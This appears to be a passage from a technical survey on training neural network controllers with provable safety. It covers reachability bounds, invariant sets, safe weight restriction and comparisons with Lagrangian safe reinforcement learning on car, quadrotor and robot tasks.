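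DSE fails when the boxes become too small. If a whole box enters one branch, that branch has probability 1, and the gradient contains no information about the other branch. Yang and Chaudhuri saw this when they shrank the thermostat's range of starting temperatures from [60, 64] to [60, 60.1]. With 200 examples, DSE then reached a safe share of 0.33, no better than training without a safety loss. Doubling the thermostat's loop to 40 steps caused the same failure in some runs, and the average safe share with 200 examples fell to 0.36, although 10,000 examples restored it to 0.99. For smooth dynamics, splitting the initial set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds and keeps the gradient usable. When the dynamics include branches, the boxes must stay wide enough during training to cover both sides of a switch, so fine splitting has to wait until the final verification.

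## What a trained controller is proved to do

A successful proof about a trained controller covers only a particular set of starting states, a particular model and, usually, a fixed number of steps. A low value of the bound loss is not a proof.

### A low loss and a proof

A proof of finite-horizon safety has four requirements:

- The enclosures are sound. Training may use unsound bounds, but the final check may not.
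- No enclosure overlaps the unsafe region at any step from 0 to T.
- This holds for every cell of the initial set, and the cells leave no gaps.
- The verifier uses the final weights.

A loss can be tiny even when one of the conditions for the proof fails. With 1,000 cells and 80 steps, there are 80,000 enclosures. If one overlaps the unsafe region with a score of 0.001 and the rest score zero, the average score is about 10^−8, but the proof fails.

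A loss can also be large when the proof succeeds. The quadrotor controller of Chaudhury and colleagues finished training with a loss of 2,382, although its enclosures avoided both obstacles. Their loss includes the distance to the goal and the volume of the boxes, and both stay above zero for any controller if the quadrotor has to travel.

The requirement about final weights is easy to miss in a training program. If the program computes enclosures, updates the weights and then stops because those enclosures passed the check, it has verified only the previous weights. Fine-tuning the controller afterwards, or storing its weights with fewer digits to fit a small processor, also produces a different network that needs its own check.

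The final check runs only once, so it can use smaller cells and tighter bounds than are practical during training. If some cells still fail, the proof still holds for the rest, and an engineer can restrict the system to starting in the cells that passed.

### What a finite-horizon proof leaves out

A proof over a fixed number of steps does not cover later steps. Suppose a car starts within 0.05 of the lane centre and drifts sideways by 0.008 per step. Its offset after 80 steps is at most 0.69, so one can prove that it stays within a limit of 0.7 for 80 steps, yet it can leave the lane at step 82. Wu and colleagues' lane-keeping episodes last 500 steps, so their 80-step proof covers the first 16% of each episode. The evidence for the rest comes only from sampled runs.

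**Time between steps.** A discrete-time proof checks the state only at each step. The quadrotor model of Chaudhury and colleagues has steps of 0.4 seconds, and its smaller obstacle is 0.6 units wide. A drone flying at 2 units per second would move 0.8 units between checks, so it could pass through the obstacle without any enclosure touching it. Tools that enclose continuous-time motion, such as DiffReach, also cover the motion between steps.

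**Model error.** The verifier bounds the model's states, which can differ from those of the physical system. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's next state and the real one, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the model's closed loop can multiply the difference between two states. The error recursion from the previous section then limits how far the real system can be from the model. With δ = 0.0001, the difference can reach 0.097 after 80 steps if L = 1.05, but never exceeds 0.002 if L = 0.95. If the lane-keeping enclosures extend to 0.65, the proof carries over to the real car for L = 0.95 but not for L = 1.05.

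The verifier can also widen every enclosure by δ, so that the proof covers the real system directly. This works only if δ is a true upper bound. For a learned model, researchers usually have to estimate δ from data, as Yang and colleagues did for CAROL. A learned model is least reliable in states its data did not include. The optimiser can make this worse by finding a controller that looks safe only because the model is wrong about the states it visits.

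The unicycle and quadrotor models of Chaudhury and colleagues have no disturbance term, so their proofs do not cover wind gusts or wheel slip. A verifier can include a disturbance if given a bound on it, but wider bounds give larger enclosures and make the proof harder.

**Rounding.** Computers round the results of most calculations. Near 0.7, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, and errors accumulate over many operations. A strictly sound program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The immrax library does not, as its developers acknowledge. In a short calculation, rounding errors are far smaller than a clearance of 0.001 but could exceed one of 10^−9.

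### The containment test

A proof can cover unlimited time if the verifier finds a forward invariant set. A set S is forward invariant if F(S), the next enclosure computed from S, lies inside S.

Suppose the enclosure S at step 22 passes this test, and the enclosures from step 0 to step 22 all avoid the unsafe region. Then every trajectory from the initial set is in S at step 22 and stays there, so the loop is safe forever for the model the verifier used.

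With stepwise bounds, the test takes almost no extra computation. The program computes each enclosure from the previous one, so E(23) = F(E(22)), and it only has to check whether E(23) lies inside E(22).

The same comparison is not valid for bounds on the unrolled loop. An unrolled bound for step 23 covers only the states the loop can reach from the initial set. The box for step 22 usually contains other states, and the unrolled bound does not limit where those states go.

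For example, take a loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 10% at every step, starting from a square of half-width 1. Unrolled bounds give the smallest boxes that contain the reachable states, with half-widths of 1.56 after one step and 1.21 after two. The second box lies inside the first, but the loop is unstable, and the half-width grows to 1.88 after three steps. A stepwise analysis would start the second step from the whole box of half-width 1.56 and get a box of half-width 2.42. That box doesn't fit inside the first, so the test correctly fails.

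Unrolled bounds can still prove safety for unlimited time if the program starts them from S. For example, the loop from an earlier section rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20% at each step. Stepwise boxes grow by 13% per step, so the containment test never succeeds, although the loop is stable. Over two steps, the loop rotates the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 64% of its length. Two-step bounds from a square S of half-width 1 therefore give a square of half-width 0.64, which lies inside S. Every trajectory that starts in S returns to S at every second step, and in between it stays within a box of half-width 1.13. If that larger box avoids the unsafe region, the loop is safe forever, even though S is not invariant.

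Chaudhury and colleagues use stepwise bounds and add a loss term that helps the containment test succeed:

L_inv = Σ ( ‖ub(t+1) − ub(t)‖ + ‖lb(t+1) − lb(t)‖ )

The sum runs from a chosen step, here 22, to the horizon, here 40. They introduced the term because, judging by sampled trajectories, an invariant set often seemed to exist near the goal, but the bounds were too loose to prove it.

This term penalises any change in the box, although containment only requires that the box not grow. In one dimension, a box that shrinks from [0, 10] to [1, 9] passes the test with a penalty of 2, while one that grows to [−0.1, 10.1] fails with a penalty of only 0.2. A term that penalised only outward movement would match the test more closely.

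The unicycle started near (0, 9.5) and had to reach a goal centred at (12, 0). With a weight of 100 on the invariance term, the loss levelled off at 1,293 after 16,400 iterations. This training produced the invariant set at step 22 mentioned in the first section, which spans 8.4 to 13.9 in x and −0.553 to 0.458 in y, about 5.6 times the area of the goal region. The set is clear of both obstacles, which are centred at (8, 8) and (4, 4). The paper does not give the range of headings, but the test has to hold for the heading too, because the vehicle's next position depends on it.

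### Training an invariant polytope

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan choose the set first and train the controller to keep the system inside it, whereas the set at step 22 came from a trajectory. They work in continuous time, where a set is invariant if the velocity on its boundary never points outwards.

A box is often the wrong shape for a set that the controller must keep the state inside. Suppose the controller sets the acceleration of a point, and the box allows positions and velocities between −1 and 1. At the corner where both are 1, the position is increasing and the controller can change only the velocity, so the point leaves the box under any controller. Many mechanical systems have this problem because a force affects position only through velocity.

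Requiring position plus velocity to also lie between −1 and 1 solves this by removing the bad corner from the set. When the position is 1, the velocity can then be at most 0, so the position cannot increase. The new set is a *polytope*, a region with flat faces, and an interval method cannot handle it directly.

Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore write the system with more variables, in what they call a *lifted system*. Each row of a matrix H describes one pair of opposite faces, and the new state is y = Hx. In the example, y has three components: position, velocity and their sum. The polytope becomes an ordinary box in y, and the lifted system follows

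dy/dt = H f(H⁺y, π(H⁺y))

where H⁺ is a matrix that recovers x from y, meaning that H⁺H is the identity. The method then works as follows:

1. Take one face of the box, such as position = 1.
2. Tighten the ranges of the other components, using the fact that the third is the sum of the first two. On this face the velocity range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0].
3. Bound the outward velocity over the tightened face, using CROWN for the controller.
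4. Repeat for every face. If no outward velocity can be positive, the polytope is invariant.

These steps amount to evaluating an embedding system, described earlier, at one point whose coordinates are the box's lower and upper limits.

The many possible choices of H⁺ all agree on real states, but they give different bounds because the box also contains combinations of y that no real state produces. The table shows this for the example with the controller u = −2 × position − 3 × velocity, listing the largest outward velocity that the bound allows on each upper face. The lower faces are symmetric.

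| How H⁺ recovers the state | Position = 1 | Velocity = 1 | Sum = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads position and velocity directly | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Reads position, and takes velocity as sum minus position | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Least-squares fit to all three components | 0 | −1 | −1.33 |
| Exact value, for comparison | 0 | −1 | −2 |

All three choices pass here, but with different margins. In a harder problem only some might pass, so Harapanahalli and Coogan train H⁺ together with the controller. They found this crucial in practice. The bound is sound for every H⁺, so training can adjust H⁺ freely, just as it can adjust the slopes in α-CROWN.

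The loss adds a penalty for each face to an ordinary loss on data:

L = L_data + λ Σ max(v + ε, 0)

Here v is the largest outward velocity that the bound allows on a face, and ε is a small margin. Once every face passes with the margin, the penalty is zero and training reduces only the ordinary loss, which is why large values of λ work well. Training stops when every v is zero or negative.

The first test used a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. The controller learned to imitate a standard linear controller while keeping a polytope invariant, even if each of 11 physical parameters was wrong by up to 2%. To tighten the bounds, the program split the disturbances into 2,048 regions and used the worst region for each face. The segway had three state components and the polytope had three pairs of faces, so this test did not need the lifting.

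Training took 595 updates and 11.4 seconds, after 139 seconds of compilation. The comparison method, *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), took 2,758 seconds. It trains a controller and then verifies it by sampling the boundary of a region defined by a Lyapunov function. However, FI-ODE's set was larger, with a volume of 0.158 compared with 0.00152 for the polytope, which was about 4.7 times narrower in each direction on average. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because their polytope stays fixed, while FI-ODE can shape its set during training. Training a Lyapunov or barrier function alongside the controller is another way to obtain guarantees for unlimited time.

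The second test was a line of vehicles that share one neural controller. Each vehicle has a position and a velocity, and a disturbance changes its acceleration by up to 10%. Every third vehicle measures its own state, and the others measure only their position and velocity relative to their neighbours. The controller learned only from the sign condition, with no ordinary loss. The lifted system has three components for each vehicle.

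| Vehicles | State components | Updates | Milliseconds per update | Compilation and training together, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 724 | 9.5 | 43 |
| 10 | 20 | 725 | 80 | 122 |
| 16 | 32 | 807 | 211 | 298 |
| 22 | 44 | 890 | 458 | 672 |
| 28 | 56 | 1,267 | 821 | 1,518 |

The time per update grew about 86-fold from 4 to 28 vehicles. That increase is modest compared with methods that divide the state space, since halving each of the 56 state components would make about 7 × 10^16 cells. The problem's structure probably also helps with scaling, because each vehicle interacts with only a few others and the polytope limits each vehicle separately.

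These guarantees hold for all time and all disturbances within the stated limits, but they assume that the controller reacts continuously. A digital controller holds its action constant for a short time, during which the state could cross a face where the outward velocity is only just zero. Keeping the outward velocity below zero by some margin on every face reduces this risk and allows for small rounding errors. The proof applies only to a system that starts inside the polytope, and staying inside does not imply settling at the centre.

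### Restricting the weights to provably safe values

When training ends without a proof, Chaudhury and colleagues suggest either bounding several steps together or training separate controllers for parts of the initial set, as Wu and colleagues do. A stronger remedy is to restrict the weights so that every permitted controller is safe.

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. In each region of the state space, it applies an action u = Kx + b for some K and b. Their method finds out which values of K and b are safe before any training:

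1. Cut the state space into cells, and cut the possible values of K and b into ranges.
2. For each cell and each range, enclose all the states that the system can reach in one step.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark any cell from which every range might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until no new cells qualify.
4. For each remaining cell, keep the ranges whose enclosures touch only remaining cells.

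In the toy lane example, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the limit is 0.7, and one cell covers offsets from 0.5 to 0.7. If u = Kx with K between −1 and 0, the next offset lies between 0 and 0.7. If K is between 0 and 0.5, the next offset can reach 1.05, which is over the limit, so the method rules out that range of K in this cell.

The program then trains a small network for each cell and *projects* its weights, changing the output layer so that K and b fall within an allowed range everywhere in the cell. The projection is a linear program that limits how much the network's output changes. Fixed logic combines the small networks into one controller, which uses the network for the current cell.

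The resulting controller is safe for unlimited time from every remaining cell, however badly training went, but it is not guaranteed to reach the goal. To prove that it does, a verifier has to check that each network moves every state in its cell into a cell closer to the goal. If some networks fail this check, an engineer can retrain just those.

In simulation, a wheeled robot with three state components had to avoid obstacles. With 552 cells and 160 ranges, computing the enclosures and the transitions between cells took about 135 seconds. Each local network had four hidden neurons, and one projection after training was enough. Sun and Shoukry also trained three ordinary networks on the same data, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons. They found starting states from which each ordinary network collided but their own controllers avoided the obstacles.

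They also drove a small robotic car around a track for several laps. To account for model error, they added a bounded disturbance when computing the enclosures, so the guarantee depends on that bound being right.

The main limitation is that computation grows quickly with the dimension of the state. For a simple linear system, going from 2 to 10 state components increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time to build the transitions from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours. The number of controller ranges stayed fixed in this test, although a controller with more inputs also has more values of K to divide. *Failing with Grace* adds that the action can jump where two cells meet, and that the method needs enough training data that agrees with the safe ranges.

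### Bounding the size of the violation

*Failing with Grace* allows some safety violations but limits their size. The method assumes known dynamics and is tested on a rectangular robot that has to move between two rooms through a corridor. Training starts from a controller fitted to 500 safe planned trajectories. In each of 50 further rounds, the program computes, for each cell, a set containing every state reachable from it in one step, and penalises any part of that set outside the safe region. The weight on this penalty rises gradually from zero.

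The program also splits cells whose next enclosure extends too far outside the safe region and merges others when it can. For one network this gave 6,990 cells, about half as many as a uniform grid of the same fineness.

| Controller | Cells after first refinement | Fall in volume outside the safe region | Fall in number of violating cells | Loss on the data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
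| Three hidden layers, fine cells | 6,990 | 84.6% | 31.6% | 3.42, 3.67 |
| Three hidden layers, coarse cells | 1,180 | 54.4% | 15.3% | 3.42, 3.61 |
| Two hidden layers, fine cells | 5,536 | 30.9% | 9.5% | 3.53, 3.79 |

Most cells that violated the limits before training still violated them afterward, but by less, so none of the three controllers has a full safety proof. Each controller had a different final penalty weight, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the network or the cells.

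For each cell the program keeps, the theorem limits the area by which the robot can overlap a wall after one step. The program removes cells that exceed this limit and are already too small to split, so the theorem does not cover them. It also does not limit what happens on later steps, since a robot that has left the safe region may be in a state that no cell covers. The bounds are most useful for showing where the controller might fail, which an engineer could use to add a backup controller or collect more data.

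### Verifying trajectories from sampled starting states

Controllers that steer a car from camera images are especially hard to verify over a whole initial set. When the car moves slightly, thousands of pixels change together, and a box that bounds each pixel separately also contains many images the camera could never produce.

An alternative is to sample starting states and verify the trajectory from each one. For each start, the verifier encloses every state the closed loop can reach under any image noise within a given limit. Each enclosure begins as a single point, so it stays tighter than one that begins as a whole cell. The training loss can use the same enclosures.

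For each sampled starting state, the proof covers infinitely many noise sequences, while test drives can cover only finitely many. For the rest of the initial set, the guarantee is only statistical. If 0.3% of starting states were unprovable, 1,000 random starts would all pass about 5% of the time. So after 1,000 successes, we can say with 95% confidence that the unprovable share is below 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the starting states are drawn at random from the same distribution as in actual use and played no part in training. The guarantee also depends on the model that turns a state into an image, and a change in lighting can make that model wrong. As with the conformal prediction check described earlier, the controller could still fail every time from a small group of starting states, which matters if a car leaves from the same parking space every morning.

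## Comparison with penalty-based safe reinforcement learning

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses sampled runs instead of enclosures. The training program runs the controller in a simulator, counts how often it breaks a limit, and penalizes violations. This approach needs no equations for the system and works on much larger problems than bound propagation.

### Putting a price on violations

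In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step earns a reward R. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost C, typically 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(x(t), u(t)) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(x(t), u(t)) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the trajectories that the controller π produces, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, which makes later steps count for less. The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the limit into one objective:

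L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. If the engineer fixes it by hand and sets it too low, the controller accepts violations in return for reward. If it is too high, the controller may barely move. Lagrangian methods learn the price instead. After each batch of episodes, the program updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

where α is a learning rate. PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the controller.

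The rule makes λ a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call *integral control*. The multiplier therefore starts too low and stays high after the violations have stopped. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show that this makes the cost oscillate. As a simple example, let g be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and suppose each extra unit of cost earns one unit of reward. Training then changes g at the rate 1 − λ, while λ changes at the rate αg. Combining the two gives

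g″ = −αg

which is the equation of a spring without friction, so the cost swings above and below its limit forever. If we also add β times the current violation to λ, the equation becomes g″ = −αg − βg′, and the swings die out.

Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term and a derivative term to the ordinary multiplier, making it a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) multiplier. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, while the PID version damped the oscillations and kept to the limit.

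A limit of 200 permits many violations. If the system must never enter the unsafe region, the limit has to be d = 0. An expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, so the CMDP constraint is then nearly the same as the property a safety proof establishes. But with d = 0, J_C − d cannot be negative, so the ordinary update rule can never lower λ.

### Learned models and learned reachability

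Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a model of the system from data and plan inside it, which takes fewer real trials. To guard against errors in the model, their method, CAP, raises the predicted cost of each action to

C(x, u) + κ U(x, u)

U measures the model's uncertainty about that state and action, and κ sets the weight of that uncertainty. After each real episode, the program raises κ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if it was below. This is the same integral rule, but it adjusts the caution about model errors instead of the penalty for a violation.

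For systems with finitely many states and actions, the CAP paper proves that a particular choice of U keeps the real expected cost within the limit with high probability, even during training. This U is usually too large to be useful. For example, in a system with 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step and a 5% allowed chance that the guarantee fails, the penalty can be about 1.1 per step even after a million visits to every state-action pair. That is more than the largest real cost. The planning problem may then have no solution, so the practical version uses a heuristic U with an adjustable κ and gives up the guarantee. That version also works on camera images.

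*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces RESPO, which learns φ(x), the probability that the system will enter the unsafe region from state x even under the safest controller. φ is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals its average over the possible next states. Where φ is near zero, RESPO trains the controller to seek reward while keeping the system safe, and where φ is near one, it trains the controller only to reduce the danger and, if possible, return to safety.

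According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), RESPO's proof that the controller converges to a local optimum requires updating φ more slowly than the controller. φ is a reachability estimate fitted to samples, not a bound, so it can be close to zero in a state from which the system crashes.

### An average over runs and a worst case over a set

An average cost can hide a few very bad runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the costs of a PID-Lagrangian controller on Car Goal, where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. The mean cost was 13.7, but one run in ten had a cost of at least 48, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83. The paper's own method reduced the mean to 0.22 and the 99% quantile to zero, so at most 1% of its runs had any cost, and those runs must have had an average cost of at least 22.

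Some methods instead constrain the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. This is closer to a worst case, but these methods still estimate it from samples.

Sampling can miss collisions even when the cost limit is zero. Suppose one starting state in 2,000 leads to a collision. A batch of 100 episodes then contains no collision about 95% of the time, so the measured cost is zero, the multiplier doesn't change, and the sampled penalty doesn't push the controller to change. A bound loss on the cell containing that state stays positive until the cell's enclosure no longer overlaps the unsafe region. However, a bound loss can also penalise a safe controller, because the enclosure may include states the system can't reach.

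Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that CMDP costs also add up over time, while a trajectory is safe only if every state in it is safe. Lagrangian methods therefore have to replace the safety requirement with a sum. A sum is the better description for some requirements, such as limiting wear on a robot's joints, which accumulates and which an engineer may accept up to a certain amount per day. A worst case over a set of starting states would weight rare starts as heavily as common ones.

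### What each approach needs

A Lagrangian method needs only the next state, reward and cost at each step, which can come from a black-box simulator or, if early violations are tolerable, the physical robot. Training with enclosures needs a model that the program can bound and, for exact gradients, differentiate. Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are a known ReLU network.

The networks trained with reachable sets are small. Each has two layers, with 8 units per layer for lane following, 10 for the car among moving obstacles, 6 for the planar quadrotors, and 16 for the three-dimensional quadrotor. The states have between 3 and 12 components. By comparison, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues ran five penalty-based methods on Car Goal with 72 observation components, using 9 million simulated steps.

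Training with enclosures usually needs more computation than a penalty method on the same small system. A tight bound usually requires splitting the initial set into many cells, and training repeats the calculation for many cells at every update. Computing one enclosure is no longer slow. Shen and Chou bounded their group of six quadrotors about 11 times faster than they simulated 100,000 sampled runs on the same graphics processor, but a penalty method doesn't simulate that many runs from each initial set. However, a penalty method may need many more samples to find rare failures.

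### Five tasks and five baselines

Wu and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a PID multiplier, CAP, RESPO, and MBPPO, which runs constrained PPO inside a learned model. The five tasks were:

- Lane following, described earlier, with a target of 80 verified steps.
- Steering a car to a goal among five moving obstacles, with a target of 50 steps.
- Flying a quadrotor in a vertical plane past five fixed obstacles, and in a separate task past five moving ones, each with a target of 50 steps.
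- Flying a quadrotor in three dimensions past five obstacles, with a target of 15 steps.

Wu and colleagues used four measures. The first table gives the two that come from the verifier. One is the share of regions of the initial set from which the verifier proved safety for the full target horizon. The other is the longest horizon over which it proved safety from every region. Wu and colleagues truncate their percentages, so a reported 0% may be slightly above zero.

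| Training method | Lane, 80 steps | Car, moving obstacles, 50 steps | 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles, 50 steps | 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles, 50 steps | 3D quadrotor, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6%, 7 | 72.8%, 6 | 0%, 5 | 0%, 3 | 0%, 3 |
| PPO with PID | 88.5%, 8 | 72.0%, 6 | 0%, 4 | 0%, 2 | 0%, 3 |
| CAP | 99.5%, 7 | 73.3%, 13 | 0%, 3 | 57.1%, 8 | 0%, 4 |
| MBPPO | 99.7%, 8 | 82.6%, 6 | 58.9%, 9 | 0%, 4 | 41.1%, 1 |
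| RESPO | 99.8%, 7 | 74.5%, 9 | 60.4%, 14 | 0%, 6 | 0%, 1 |
| With bound loss | 100%, 80 | 100%, 50 | 100%, 50 | 100%, 50 | 100%, 15 |

The other two measures come from simulation. The next table gives the share of ten million sampled starting states from which the system stayed safe for a whole 500-step episode, and the average reward over ten episodes.

| Training method | Lane | Car, moving obstacles | 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 3D quadrotor |
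|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 99.9%, 326 | 87.8%, 303 | 83.4%, 405 | 99.6%, 371 | 81.2%, 132 |
| PPO with PID | 99.9%, about 325 | 89.4%, 287 | 97.5%, 411 | 99.6%, 371 | 88.3%, 145 |
| CAP | 99.9%, 357 | 89.5%, 393 | 99.5%, 393 | 99.2%, 362 | 59.2%, 141 |
| MBPPO | 99.9%, 382 | 94.2%, 375 | 84.5%, 399 | 99.3%, 374 | 73.1%, 132 |
| RESPO | 99.9%, 383 | 89.6%, 391 | 99.9%, 339 | 99.1%, 373 | 21.3%, 79 |
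| With bound loss | 100%, 214 | 100%, 401 | 100%, 401 | 100%, 364 | 100%, 122 |

Only the controllers trained with the bound loss had no violations in any sampled episode. Since all ten million sampled starts were safe, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10 million starts are unsafe over the full episode. For the first 15 to 80 steps, the proof rules out any violation, at least in the neural model.

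Wu and colleagues also measured the sampled safe share at the target horizon. For both car tasks and the quadrotor with moving obstacles, it equalled the share over 500 steps for every method, so nearly all violations happened within the horizon that the bound loss covers. This helps explain why the bound-trained controllers stayed safe long after their proofs ended. On the other two tasks, some violations came later. For example, MBPPO's safe share with fixed obstacles fell from 99.9% at step 50 to 84.5% over the full episode, and RESPO's on the 3D quadrotor fell from 65.7% at step 15 to 21.3%.

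### What failing to verify means

The baselines' short verified horizons do not show that these controllers are unsafe. On the quadrotor with moving obstacles, the verifier did not prove 50-step safety on any region for four of the five baselines, yet over 99% of sampled starts were safe for each of these four. Unsafe starts this rare can hardly explain a failure on every region, so the main cause must be loose bounds. These controllers were never trained to be easy to bound, and the result mostly confirms that they are hard to bound.

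For the car among moving obstacles, some of the baselines' verification failures reflected real violations, since 6% to 12% of their sampled starts broke a limit within 50 steps. The share of regions proved safe was also 12 to 17 percentage points lower than the share of sampled starts that were safe. This gap comes from loose bounds and from regions that contain both safe and unsafe starts.

The 3D quadrotor gives the strongest evidence against relying on penalties alone. The baselines broke a limit within 15 steps (0.3 seconds of flight) from between 11% and 36% of starts. These violations were avoidable, because the bound-trained controllers were provably safe from every start in the same set. Part of the difference may come from tuning, though, since RESPO's safe share of 21.3% is so low that it may reflect poor settings for this task rather than a weakness of the method.

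The two verifier measures can also rank controllers in opposite orders, because the maximum horizon depends only on the worst region. On the 3D quadrotor, MBPPO was provably safe for 15 steps on 41.1% of regions but had a maximum horizon of 1, while CAP had a maximum horizon of 4 but was not provably safe for 15 steps on any region. In lane following, the PID controller had the smallest share of proved regions but tied for the longest horizon among the baselines. The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement sounds. On the same task, going from 8 steps to 80 sounds like a larger improvement than going from 99.8% of regions to 100%.

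The share of proved regions is useful when an engineer can restrict where the car starts, and the maximum horizon is useful when the engineer cannot.

Wu and colleagues also allowed their method several controllers per task, while each baseline had one. The extra controllers explain only part of the advantage. On the three quadrotor tasks, the single controllers from the ablation described earlier were verifiable on a share of regions about 34 to 40 percentage points higher than the best baseline's.

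### The price in reward

Compared with the highest-reward baseline on each task, the bound-trained controllers earned 44% less reward in lane following, 16% less on the 3D quadrotor, and 2 to 3% less on the two 2D quadrotor tasks. They earned 2% more for the car among moving obstacles. Most of the small differences are within the noise. On the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, for example, the bound-trained controller earned 401 ± 20 and the baseline earned 411 ± 25.

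The drop in lane following is too large to be noise. Each step earns e^(−d), where d is the distance from driving straight ahead in the centre of the lane at the target speed, so an episode can earn at most 500. A reward of 214 corresponds to a constant distance of about 0.85, and 383 to about 0.27. The bound-trained car probably drove below the target speed. A slower car moves less sideways per step at a given angle, so its enclosures grow more slowly and the proof becomes easier.

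On the 3D quadrotor, the PID controller earned a reward of 145 but was unsafe from about 12% of starts, while the bound-trained controllers earned 122 and were safe from all sampled starts. These rewards are not directly comparable, because the baselines earn theirs while breaking limits. We also can't attribute the whole drop in reward to the bounds, because the same training added a large penalty for unsafe states.

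Wu and colleagues also started from a controller that a safe reinforcement learning method had already trained, and kept that method's loss throughout, so their results show what bounds add to penalties, not how the two compare. A cleaner test would continue training the same initial controller for the same time with the bound loss switched off. It would also help to give the baselines wider safety margins, since a penalty that starts well before the limit might make some of them easier to verify.

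All the results concern small neural models of cars and drones, so they apply to real vehicles only as far as those models are accurate.

### Unknown dynamics

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues dropped the assumption of known dynamics. Their algorithm, ReCORS, learns a neural model of the system and uses conformal prediction to estimate how far the real state may be from the predicted one at each step. It widens each predicted state by this error to get the set for that step. One loss term penalises the worst violation in these sets, and another rewards the controller for becoming safer towards the end of the horizon. The horizon grows by one step whenever the sets are safe and the error estimates are reliable enough, or after a fixed number of epochs. The group overlaps with that of Wu and colleagues, so this study isn't an independent replication.

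Each of these sets surrounds a single predicted trajectory, so the program does not have to pass a whole region of starting states through the network. It can therefore handle 72 observation components and controllers with two or three layers of 256 units, but the guarantee is only statistical.

The theorem behind the guarantee multiplies three factors. In the experiments, the program tested 2,000 new starting states, with an allowed prediction failure of 10% and a statistical error of 5%. If all 2,000 trajectories pass, the guaranteed probability of safety is

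(1 − 0.030) × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

The 0.030 allows for the finite number of tests. With these settings, even a perfect result can't guarantee more than 83% safety. The theorem also assumes that the error estimate is reliable for every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across starting states.

The comparison of ReCORS with five penalty-based methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and RESPO, covered seven environments. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, none of the baselines had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS kept a high guarantee to at least 50. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian and another baseline, CRPO, earned more reward than ReCORS but had worse guarantees.

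On the quadrotors, the RESPO and CRPO controllers earned very little reward but were verified for about as long as the ReCORS controllers, because the drone had learned to stay almost in place. A verified horizon alone is therefore not a good measure of a controller. The same problem could occur with a bound loss if the reward term were too weak, since a hovering drone is also easy to bound.

### Checking penalty-trained controllers afterwards

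In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used no verification bounds in training. They trained a small robot with a laser scanner to reach goals among eight cylindrical obstacles, and their own method, VIA, limits the CVaR of the cost. They then checked every state the trained robots had visited. For each one, they computed a set containing every action the controller could take if each input were wrong by up to 0.01, simulated nine actions from that set for one control interval, and looked for collisions. The *safety rate* is the share of states that pass. He and colleagues say this rate doesn't prove safety, because only the bounds on the action are guaranteed.

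| Method | What it limits | Runs ending in a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| TD7 | Nothing | 12.0% | Not reported | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

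He and colleagues emphasise that RCPO had the lowest average cost but not the highest safety rate, so the average cost misses some risks. This comparison is weak evidence because the average costs of RCPO (1.17 ± 1.46) and VIA (1.52 ± 1.53) are so close. SAC-Lagrangian is better evidence because it collided in more than a third of its runs, more than twice as often as the unconstrained TD3, yet its average cost was only 3.52.

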